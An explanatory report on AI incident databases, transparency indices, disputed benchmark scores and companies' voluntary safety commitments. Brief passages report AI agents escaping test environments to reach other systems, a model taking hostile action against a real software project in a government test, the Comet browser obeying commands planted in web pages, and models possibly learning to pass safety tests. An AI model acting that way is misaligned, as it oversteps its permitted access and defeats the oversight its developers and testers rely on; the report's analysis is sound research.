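The OECD monitor had 9,218 incidents by mid-2026. Allmendinger and colleagues removed events without harm and merged duplicates, which left 6,129, about a third fewer. Some of the missing entries were genuine incidents that AIID or AIAAIC also had, so the share that were wrong or repeated within the monitor was lower. The merged list probably still has some duplicates, because the researchers told their software to keep records separate in doubtful cases.

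Overcounting on this scale is a good reason not to treat the number of entries as the number of incidents, but a database with false entries can still be missing real incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* argues that so much harm goes unreported that even a database with some overcounting probably gives a reasonable lower bound. That is plausible for harmful chatbot conversations, which are mostly private. It is less likely to hold for fatal crashes involving self-driving cars, because the press probably finds nearly every case, so a few duplicates could push the count above the true number.

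### What companies report themselves

Since 2023, AIID's editors have marked reports in which a developer or operator publicly responds to an incident. They had marked 163 by March 2025, but Richards and colleagues found that 97% did not meet the database's definition of a response. Many were reactions from victims or legislators, and others were remarks that a journalist or regulator had obtained from a company. Only about five were official statements that a company had volunteered. These included a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had posted racist messages, and a report from the maker of a security robot that had collided with a toddler. The companies promised to learn from the incidents but did not explain what they would change.

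Companies know more about AI failures than they publish. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), McGregor says that many of them collect user complaints, bug reports and warnings about flaws in their models, even if they do not call these incidents. He had hoped that companies would share such records with AIID, but after eight years they mostly have not. He thinks the main reason is fear of lawsuits.

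When companies do publish counts, these can far exceed what the press could find, because a developer can search millions of conversations. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that a company's figures can rise because it has invested in detection, and that they include harms it prevented.

Some failures happen where no journalist could see them. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and reached other systems. These incidents could easily have been missing from every press-based database if the companies had said nothing.

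Outside testers can also reveal such events. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, an Anthropic model took hostile action against a real software project. The public learned of it in October, when the institute published its account. The institute had also repeated the scenario under different conditions to study the model's behaviour, which a reporter could not have done. Anthropic published its own assessment the same month, so readers could compare the two accounts. The institute said no harm resulted, so under the OECD's definitions the event might count as a hazard rather than an incident, and anyone counting only incidents would leave it out.

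These cases show that companies and testers sometimes publish embarrassing events, but not how often they keep such events private. The press can report harm that a company would prefer to hide, or that no company knows about. In the Westfield case, neither the developer of the software nor the person who used it was publicly known, so it is hard to see which company would have filed a report. But reporters rarely learn about failures in private tests, and they usually cannot say what went wrong inside a system. Press databases are therefore the better starting point for studying harm to the public, though a company's own account is often the only source on its internal failures.

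### Combining three kinds of report

CSET proposes combining three kinds of incident report. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency. People and organisations could report others voluntarily, following published guidelines. Members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups would also have an easy way to report what they had seen. All three kinds of report would include a standard set of details, and an independent agency would investigate the most significant incidents.

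CSET argues that each kind of report has gaps when used alone. It found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare, which is consistent with the low reporting rates in hospitals. Mandatory reports can include events inside companies, but only those the law covers. Citizens can report harm that a company has overlooked or concealed, but they seldom know its technical cause.

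The proposal would still leave gaps, because all three routes depend on somebody noticing the failure. The credit-scoring model's failure could therefore go unreported. CSET also suggests exploring automated collection of technical data, which could help where no person has noticed a problem. But Paeth and colleagues caution that even mandatory reporting will leave some facts unknown, because systems change and their operators may lose or destroy the logs.

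Analysts could also check how many citizen-reported incidents the companies had reported too, if the records allowed them to match reports of the same event. They would still learn little about failures that only the companies could see.

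## What do model cards leave out, and does what they say hold up?

AI developers usually publish how well a new model performs and what customers may use it for. They publish much less about its training data, the computing power behind it, how they tested it for risks and how people use it. Companies have released some of the missing information when researchers asked for it, but some of it may not exist because nobody ran the tests. Outsiders have checked a few published results. In one well-known case, a developer announced a score of 25% on a mathematics test, but the publicly available version of the model scored about 10%.

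### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that many products can be built on. Since 2023, researchers from Stanford and other universities have graded the companies that build these models on 100 indicators. A company earns one point per indicator for making a particular fact public, such as the size of its training data or the names of outside bodies that tested the model before release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports what appears to be the latest round of grading.

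The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from websites, model cards and other public documents. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. All 13 companies could then respond. On average, they corrected, clarified or added to the answers on 19 indicators, which raised their scores by almost ten points.

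The researchers also used an AI search tool to look for disclosures by the six companies that had not written reports. On average, the tool found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and it missed information that they had found on eight. A blank in such an index can therefore mean that the compilers overlooked a disclosure.

A company can earn a point without disclosing the fact in question. For example, a company that rents its computers may not know how much energy they used, but it can still earn the point by explaining this and naming the supplier that has the figure.

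### Where the blanks are

The average score in 2025 was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored between 31 and 46. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each.

These were the emptiest of the main subjects:

| Subject | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|
| Size, languages and content of the training data | 15% | 8 of 13 |
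| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% | 6 of 13 |
| Computing power, energy and hardware used in training | 26% | 4 of 13 |
| Which customers and products use the model | 29% | 4 of 13 |
| Where the training data came from | 31% | 3 of 13 |
| Risks considered and tested | 32% | 4 of 13 |

Companies did much better on their rules for acceptable use (69%) and on safeguards for products built with their models (75%). Every company published its terms of use.

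Twelve of the 13 companies published results from tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that would let an outsider repeat the tests. Four companies tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Eight listed the safeguards built into their models, but only three published evidence of how well these worked.

No company adequately disclosed how much of its test material was also in the training data. This matters because a model trained on the test questions can score well by memorizing the answers.

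The Index covers each company's flagship model as of May 2025, and these companies' documents may all have changed since. At least one gap has persisted, in what developers disclose about training data. In August 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable models that anyone can download, and none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

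### Did companies become less open?

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The researchers changed the test in 2025, so the drop that year doesn't necessarily mean companies became less open. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were rewritten, merged or split versions of old ones, and nine were unchanged. Some of the revised indicators became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point with a description as vague as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

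The set of companies scored also changed. Four of the 13 were new to the Index, and they averaged 22 points. The nine that the researchers had also scored in 2024 averaged 49, down from about 55. That is a fall of about six points, compared with 17 for the overall average. The six-point fall probably comes partly from the stricter indicators and partly from Anthropic and Mistral no longer writing their own reports.

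Individual disclosures are better evidence of a decline. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power. A year later, neither company disclosed this information for its newer model. Meta still gave the type of chips it used, but reported their total hours of use instead of their number. But IBM and Writer became more open, gaining 31 and 16 points.

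Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to write a report, compared with 30% in 2025.

### What companies published when someone asked

For the first edition, the researchers relied on what companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies to answer the indicators themselves, and 14 did. On average, these companies published new information on 16.6 indicators, which Wan and colleagues credit with much of the rise in scores from 37 to 58. At three companies, including AI21 Labs and Writer, new information accounted for about half of the points.

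The companies presumably already knew most of these facts but had not published them. Several disclosed for the first time how much computing power they had used, and others explained how they enforced their usage policies. Some of the new answers were more mundane, such as a statement that the company did not pay people to create training data. Readers could not have told from the earlier blanks whether a company was hiding something or simply had nothing to report.

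In the 2025 scores, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while those whose reports were written by the researchers averaged 25. On 59% of the indicators about how companies build their models, no company in the second group scored a point.

Less open companies may also be less likely to take part. To test this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on already public material, such as terms of use or downloadable model files. Companies that wrote reports scored 4.6 out of six on these and the others scored 3.5, a gap of about a quarter, compared with more than half for total scores. Differences in openness therefore explain part of the gap in total scores, but asking a company directly also seems to reveal much that a search cannot.

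### Agents without safety tests of their own

A model card usually describes a model by itself, but many people now use models inside agents, which can browse websites, edit files or make purchases. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025 and tried to fill in 45 fields on each one from public documents and emails with developers.

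The researchers found no information for 17% of all fields and 56% of the fields about safety and testing. Developers had published no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers had published capability scores for nine agents.

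Nearly all the agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which may have published safety tests of those models. Staufer and colleagues counted only information about the agent, so the 25 blanks do not rule out tests of the underlying model. But tests of a model on its own can miss risks that come from an agent's tools and permissions. Perplexity's Comet, for example, is a web browser that acts for its user with little supervision. In 2025, security researchers found that it could treat text on a malicious web page as commands. Staufer and colleagues found no safety tests specific to Comet and no sign of outside testing.

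Some of the blanks may be mistakes. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but the developers of only four agents sent substantive comments. Companies gave the Foundation Model Transparency Index much more help in finding what its researchers had missed.

### Model cards from smaller developers

Hugging Face is a website where anyone can publish an AI model. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined its 74,970 models as of October 2022. Only 43% had a model card, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then used software to check which standard sections each card contained:

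| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2% | 9% |

The software searched for keywords, so it could have missed a limitation that a developer mentioned in passing. It detected test results in only 27% of evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards.

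Lack of time does not fully explain the missing sections. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. A card written that quickly can only describe tests that have already been done. Tools also saved developers work by automatically filling in about 85% of the environmental sections.

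A smaller and more recent analysis, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), found evaluation metrics in over 90% of 100 Hugging Face model cards. This is not good evidence that cards have improved, because the researchers deliberately chose a varied set and used different categories from the earlier analysis. Even in this set, about 80% of the cards had nothing on interpretability, or how to understand why a model gives its answers.

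### What outside research can and cannot fill in

Independent researchers often study subjects that developers neglect. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared 186 reports developers issued with their models to 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. They looked for seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They scored each source from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough detail to understand the test). Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

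That comparison favors the outside studies. The researchers found those studies by searching for each subject, so a study of bias was in the sample because it covered bias. They included a developer's report because it came with a model, so it could score zero on all seven subjects. The scores also measure detail, not the quality of the tests.

Outsiders cannot fill every gap in what developers report. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of data workers and moderators, and outside researchers had published almost nothing on them either. Outsiders can test a model for bias by asking it questions, but they cannot find out that way what a contractor paid the people who labelled its training data. They also cannot measure the electricity used in training, and developers have reported less about environmental impact since late 2023.

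Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people involved in developing models. One said that companies often run social impact tests only if the tests help sell the product, affect business results or are required by regulators. To report on some of these subjects, a company would first have to run the tests.

### OpenAI's o3 and the mathematics test

None of these studies checked whether the disclosures were true. A company can earn a point in the Foundation Model Transparency Index for publishing a test result even if nobody else can reproduce it. Someone has to rerun the test to check the result.

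In 2025, the research group Epoch AI tested OpenAI's o3 model on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI had claimed a score of about 25% when it announced o3 in December 2024. The released model scored about 10% in Epoch AI's test, according to Dataconomy.

The two tests differed in several ways. As BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports, Epoch AI pointed out that one version of FrontierMath had 180 problems and a later one had 290. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, said the public version was a different model and used less computing power at every setting than the version it had tested. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released model for speed and practical use, which could lead to different scores.

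The extra problems alone probably cannot explain the gap, so at least some of it likely comes from the change of model or computing power. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the later version kept those problems, a model that solved the same 45 and none of the 110 new ones would still score 16%.

The gap therefore seems to result from different test setups and does not show that OpenAI's original figure was false. But anyone who took the 25% to describe the product they could use would have been badly misled. A model card can prevent this by stating which version the company tested, on which problems and with how much computing power.

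FrontierMath itself had a disclosure problem. OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark, and many of the mathematicians who wrote its problems did not know OpenAI was involved. Epoch AI says in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the partnership, and admits that it should have been more open with contributors. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch AI kept a separate set private to keep independent testing possible.

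Epoch AI's financial tie to OpenAI is a reason for caution about its independence, although it published a result that made OpenAI look worse. The agreement not to train on the problems is harder for outsiders to verify. A published measure of the overlap between test and training data would help, but no company in the 2025 Index adequately disclosed one.

### Choosing which result to publish

A score can be accurate and still mislead if a company chose it from many. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. The paper found that some developers could test several versions in private and publish only the best score, and that Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

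The website's operator disputed the analysis, arguing that the ranking was not unfair to a developer just because a competitor submitted more versions. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. If their account of the private tests is right, the reporting was selective even if every published score was correct.

The highest of many scores can be too high by chance alone. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points above the versions' true level. Collecting new votes after the release would remove this advantage, but only if the company released the version it had tested.

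Meta did not always do so. Dataconomy reports that the company admitted promoting scores from a version of a model other than the one available to the public. As with o3, customers could not use the model that was tested. Meta's case involves selective reporting as well as a different setup, because the company advertised one version's score while offering people another.

Outsiders can check some disclosures without testing a model. Perplexity publishes the names its bots use so that websites can recognise and block them. Staufer and colleagues cite a finding by Cloudflare, a website security company, that undeclared Perplexity bots had used generic names to get around blocks. If Cloudflare was right, Perplexity's list was accurate about the names on it but incomplete.

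Simple errors are another possibility, and independent studies contain them too. Liang and colleagues state that 44.2% of models had a card, but their counts give 42.8%. Wan and colleagues give Anthropic's score as both 43 and 46, and Meta's as both 28 and 31. Only the higher scores produce the average of 40.69 in their results.

Outsiders tend to check famous models and surprising claims, so these cases are unlikely to be typical, and we can't use them to estimate how often developers' published results fail to hold up. Rerunning a random sample of the tests reported in system cards would give a better estimate. That would be difficult at present because few companies publish their code and prompts, and the tested version of a model may no longer be available.

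Safety claims are harder still to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can clearly confirm or refute. She adds that a good score on a test of whether a model behaves as intended may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests. Repeating the test would then give the same score without showing whether the model is safe.

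### Which omissions do the companies' reasons cover?

Some of the reasons companies give for leaving things out are more convincing than others. For 27 of the Index's 100 indicators, Anthropic said that the information was proprietary and that keeping it private protected its competitive advantage. Google explained its omissions in more detail.

Google's case for withholding information is strongest for computing power and model design. It argued that exact figures, combined with other published details, could help competitors copy its methods or help attackers find weaknesses. IBM and Writer do publish their computing power, energy use and costs, so disclosure is possible. IBM put the cost of one model at about $10 million. But the companies thought to use the most computing power are also the most secretive about it, and they probably have more to lose, so IBM's example doesn't show that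 Google could publish the same figures with as little harm to itself.

Google cited the risk of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a source that a developer is likely to use, as a reason to withhold details about training data. That risk is a good reason not to name a website that anyone can edit, but it hardly justifies withholding the total amount of data or the mix of languages. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from discussing their data, which would better explain why they say so little about it.

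Google said that the industry had no standard way to measure environmental impact. That makes comparisons between companies difficult, but a company can still publish an estimate and explain its method. Meta estimated that training Llama 4 emitted 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, before accounting for its clean energy purchases.

The danger of misuse could justify withholding some of the prompts used in risk tests. Questions about making weapons might help someone make one, and publishing them could also spoil the test for future models. But a company can withhold those prompts and still publish the overall results, the names of outside testers and evidence that its safeguards work. Even on security, eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed measures they take to stop people from stealing their models.

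These arguments do little to explain why companies do not publish the overlap between their tests and their training data. A competitor or an attacker would learn very little from the percentage. But measuring it takes work, and a high figure would make a good score look less impressive. Companies may also withhold other information to avoid embarrassment. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that companies avoid reporting on the environment because they "don't want to make themselves look bad".

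What counts as too sensitive to publish can also change. Anthropic scored zero on computing power in the 2025 Index, which asks, among other things, how companies divide their computing power between teams. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* included figures on how the company allocates its own. Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler argue in *AI leaders say they want transparency* (2026) that companies already track how much computing power goes into new models and should be legally required to publish it.

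## Do AI companies keep their safety commitments, and can outsiders tell?

By the end of 2024, AI companies had published evidence of keeping about half of what they promised the White House in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework by the following February, and at most ten did so on time. The Seoul promise was easy to check because it specified a document and a date. Most of the White House promises specified neither, so outsiders usually can't tell a broken promise from one that a company kept without saying so.

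### The White House commitments

Seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models in search of dangers (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect their models from theft and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated images and audio, report publicly on their models, study risks to society and help with major social problems.

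Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the fullest check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence published by each of the 16 companies by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator combinations and agreed on 76%, and the team settled the rest by discussion. They would have agreed on half if they had awarded points at random at about the same rate as in the final scores, so the scoring depended a good deal on judgement.

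The average score was 53.3%, according to the results section of the published paper (its abstract gives 54%, and the journal's web page gives 52%). OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest, with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

The researchers gave companies some points automatically when a measure did not apply to them. Eight companies whose flagship models did not produce images or audio each received all four points for marking such content. Palantir received three points for protecting its models because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. Leaving out these 35 combinations lowers the average to about 50%.

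The six top scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Each member received two of the 30 points for sharing information through the forum, but that explains only about seven percentage points of the 33-point gap.

### How a company earns a point

The companies promised to set up "a robust insider threat detection program", meaning a way to catch employees who might steal or leak a model. Wang and colleagues gave a company a point if it had published evidence of such a programme covering its own models or AI services.

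Anthropic earned the point because its safety policy indicated that it had an insider risk programme. Google did not, because the researchers found no clear sign of a programme covering its Gemini models. IBM and Salesforce also scored zero, because they sell such security services to customers but had not clearly said that they used them to protect their own models. Palantir received its automatic point, and the other 11 companies scored zero.

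Google probably scored zero because it had not described its work on detecting disloyal employees in relation to Gemini, rather than because it did no such work. Anthropic's point is also weak evidence of what the company did, because the researchers accepted its own document and nobody inspected the programme. The researchers deliberately used only what companies had published about themselves, leaving out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. The scores therefore measure how completely companies documented their promises, and a company could earn a point with a false statement.

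### What a zero can mean

A score of zero can mean that a company broke its commitment or that it kept the commitment without publishing evidence. Only the sixth of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything.

The sixth commitment is therefore the best place to look for broken promises. It has seven indicators, and the 16 companies earned 72 of the 112 available points, or 64%. All 16 described what their models could do, and all but Apple listed uses they prohibited. But only five published tests for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and only five published results of adversarial tests used to decide whether a model was fit for release.

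Even these gaps are not all breaches, because the commitments had a limited scope. The seven original signatories' commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4. For the companies that joined in September, the commitments covered models more powerful than each company's own best model at the time. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model or system at the end of 2024. Microsoft's was Phi-4, a small model that may have been outside the scope.

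Other commitments were too vague for anyone to judge whether a company had kept them. For example, companies promised to work on "protecting children" without saying from what or how. Meta earned this point for working with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some sexual exploitation of children. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that undermined it. The wording was loose enough that a stricter scorer could have denied Meta the point on the same evidence.

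### Why security is the hardest promise to check

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Companies averaged 17%, and Wang and colleagues list 11 that scored zero. No company had published enough evidence to earn all three points.

The 11 companies listed as scoring zero include Palantir, although the paper's table gives Palantir full marks by default. Counting those marks raises the average score to 23% and leaves ten companies with zero. Neither count shows that the companies scoring zero left their models unprotected.

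Companies have a better reason to withhold details about security than about most subjects, because those details could help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three indicators, so some disclosure seems possible without much danger. A company can say that it restricts access to the weights to staff who need it, as OpenAI and Microsoft did, without naming those staff or describing the access controls.

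Such a general statement is safe to publish mainly because it gives so little detail, which also makes it hard to check. An outsider who reads that access is restricted doesn't learn whether ten people can copy the weights or a thousand. Publishing more detail would eventually become dangerous, so a real test of this promise probably has to happen in private, with the tester publishing only the result.

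### Who met the Seoul deadline?

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish a safety framework, a policy for handling severe dangers from their models. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the commitments, the companies also agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

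Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that ten of the 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, and gave six companies an F.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and first proposed frameworks of this kind, keeps a more lenient list that records only whether a company has published one. In the December 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the original 16 companies still had no qualifying framework: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on its devices. These six presumably had no suitable framework that February either, so at most ten companies met the deadline.

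The UK government had added more companies to the official list by 7 February 2025, and the list eventually reached 20. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 frameworks that existed by December. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine gave conditions for halting a release and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi company G42.

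| What counts as keeping the promise | Companies that did |
|---|---|
| Publishing a framework by the deadline | 10 of 16 at most |
| Fulfilling every part by the deadline, according to The Midas Project | 6 of 16 |
| Publishing a framework by December 2025 | 12 of 20 |
| Publishing one with thresholds and both halting conditions by December 2025 | 6 of 20 |

Publication is also a matter of degree. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) still described xAI's framework as a draft in July 2025, five months after the deadline. OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) pointed to a framework the company had first published in December 2023, five months before it made the promise at the Seoul summit. This counts as keeping the promise, but OpenAI would have had a framework even without the summit.

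### Google's late model card

The Seoul text is much less precise about individual models, as a dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed. Google opened the model to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It published a short card about three weeks later and a fuller report at the end of April. That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

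Google had explained the missing card by calling the March release experimental. In response to the lawmakers' accusation, it said that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked its models.

The lawmakers had a good case that Google had been less open than it promised. The Seoul text calls for "public transparency" from companies about how they assess risks, with no exception for experimental releases. But it sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model, so Google could publish weeks after the release without clearly breaking its commitment.

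It matters more whether Google assessed the risks before it released the model, because the Seoul text does require that. A late model card doesn't show whether the tests were done on time unless it gives the date of each test and the version tested. With those details, the lawmakers and Google would have had much less to argue about.

### Promises that change

Companies can also change a commitment before it constrains them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger limit. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

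The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons. But its promise not to develop or release a model with intolerable risks applies regardless of what competitors do. A company that makes this promise conditional on competitors' actions has arguably departed from what it agreed to in Seoul, though it would not break the promise in practice until it developed or released a model above its risk threshold. Each company also sets its own threshold and can change it.

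This makes it easy to overestimate how well companies keep their commitments. If a company drops a pledge in March and then in April does what the pledge ruled out, anyone who compares its conduct with the April policy will find no breach. Outsiders need the old policy and the date it changed to see that the company dropped the pledge first.

### What the safety index measures

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published the latest edition of its index in July 2026. It covers nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in each area and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

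| Company | Grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

Most of the evidence seems to be public, such as model cards, research papers and test results. The survey fills gaps in public documents. Of its 34 questions, 16 are about whistleblower policies, and others cover outside testing and how companies use new models internally before release. The answers are also self-reported, and outsiders have little to check them against on subjects like internal use.

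The five companies that answered the survey averaged 1.83, and the four that did not averaged 0.58. Part of this gap exists because answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators. The rest could come from the extra information in the answers or from more careful companies being more willing to answer. The same problem arises when comparing transparency scores. Answering does not guarantee a better grade, since Z.ai answered and scored only 0.01 points higher than Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

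The index is a poor measure of whether companies keep their promises, because it grades how good their safety practices are. A company that made no commitments and did nothing about safety would fail without having broken any. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence, which is a political position. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that Mistral told the news agency AFP the index did not suit its way of developing AI. But Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments, and in 2026 the institute was still advising it to publish a full safety framework. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had also signed and had no framework more than two years later.

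One advantage of the index over Wang and colleagues' scores is that its experts could consider evidence from outside the companies. They could mark down a company whose documents looked good but whose conduct did not match. However, the institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed.

### When other evidence contradicts the company

Some companies have counted promises as kept when outsiders would not. Wang and colleagues found that Meta counted its public documents as sharing information with other companies and governments, but the researchers accepted only information that was not already public. Salesforce said it had kept its promise to reward outsiders who report flaws, but did not say that its reward scheme covered its AI systems. Both disagreements are about what the promise meant, and neither company seems to have made anything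 up.

Evidence from inside a company can be more damaging. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the commitments, repeats a whistleblower's account from the *Washington Post*. The whistleblower said that OpenAI had rushed through its tests of GPT-4o in a week, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," the whistleblower said. OpenAI nevertheless wrote in its Paris update that it was advancing safety through "rigorous internal processes".

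If the whistleblower was right, OpenAI technically kept its promise to test the model but tested it badly. Wang and colleagues could not have accounted for this because they excluded press reports and scored OpenAI on a different model, o1. Any study that relies on company documents is likely to miss this kind of failure.

The Future of Life Institute gives a similar example. Meta's written whistleblowing policy earned reasonable marks, but the institute says Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement that stopped a critic from speaking against the company.

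A company may also vouch for uses of its AI that it cannot observe. According to the institute's report, journalists asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the possible role of its AI in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei said he did not know how the system had been used, but maintained that the use did not violate Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision. He may be right, but neither Anthropic nor anyone else can show this without a record of how the military used the system.

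### When outsiders may be wrong

There seems to be no clear case on record of outsiders accusing an AI company of breaking a safety commitment that later evidence proved it had kept. This is only weak evidence that such accusations are accurate, because a company usually has to publish private information to clear its name and may prefer to put up with the accusation.

Several accusations were weaker than they sounded. Wang and colleagues list Palantir among the companies for which they found no evidence of weight protection, though by their own reasoning Palantir had no frontier model to protect. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that Meta did not appear to test whether its models could copy themselves, a danger mentioned in the White House commitments. Meta agreed that it had no specific test for this, but said it tested for autonomous hacking, which could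 be an early sign of the same ability. Whether this met the commitments depends on how closely the tests had to follow their wording.

Accusations can also go out of date. In 2024 Stein-Perlman said that OpenAI's bug bounty program excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for its bug bounties as of the end of that year. OpenAI may have widened them by then, or Wang and colleagues may have used a looser test.

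The lack of a deadline also makes it hard to tell whether companies kept an earlier commitment. After a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, four developers agreed to let the British government's AI safety institute test their models before release. By April 2024, three of them had not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. They had broken the commitment only if they had released a major model in the meantime.

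### What would make a commitment checkable

A commitment is easy to check if it names a measure, sets a date and leaves a published record. The promise companies made in Seoul to publish a framework came closest to doing all three, which is why The Midas Project could grade all 16 companies within nine days. Its measure was weak, because companies could publish a framework that left out the thresholds or the conditions for stopping.

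A measure of compliance needs a definition of failure. Stein-Perlman pointed out that a company could reward reports of a few minor flaws, exclude most problems with its models and still arguably comply with the White House commitments. A better commitment would list the problems that the reward scheme must cover, such as ways to get around a model's safeguards. Wang and colleagues also recommend tailoring commitments to each company's activities, so that a company without models doesn't score points for protecting them.

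A fixed date works for a single task, such as publishing a framework. For tests of new models, the deadline should depend on the release. Google could have promised to publish its results by the day anyone outside the company could first use a model, even if it called the release experimental. Outsiders could then have checked whether Gemini 2.5 Pro met the deadline.

For the insider-threat promise, a company could commit to having an outside tester attempt an unauthorised copy of its model's weights every year. It would publish the tester's name, the date and whether the attempt succeeded, but not the method. Outsiders would learn more about the company's security from this than from a statement that a programme exists, and the disclosure would give a thief little help.

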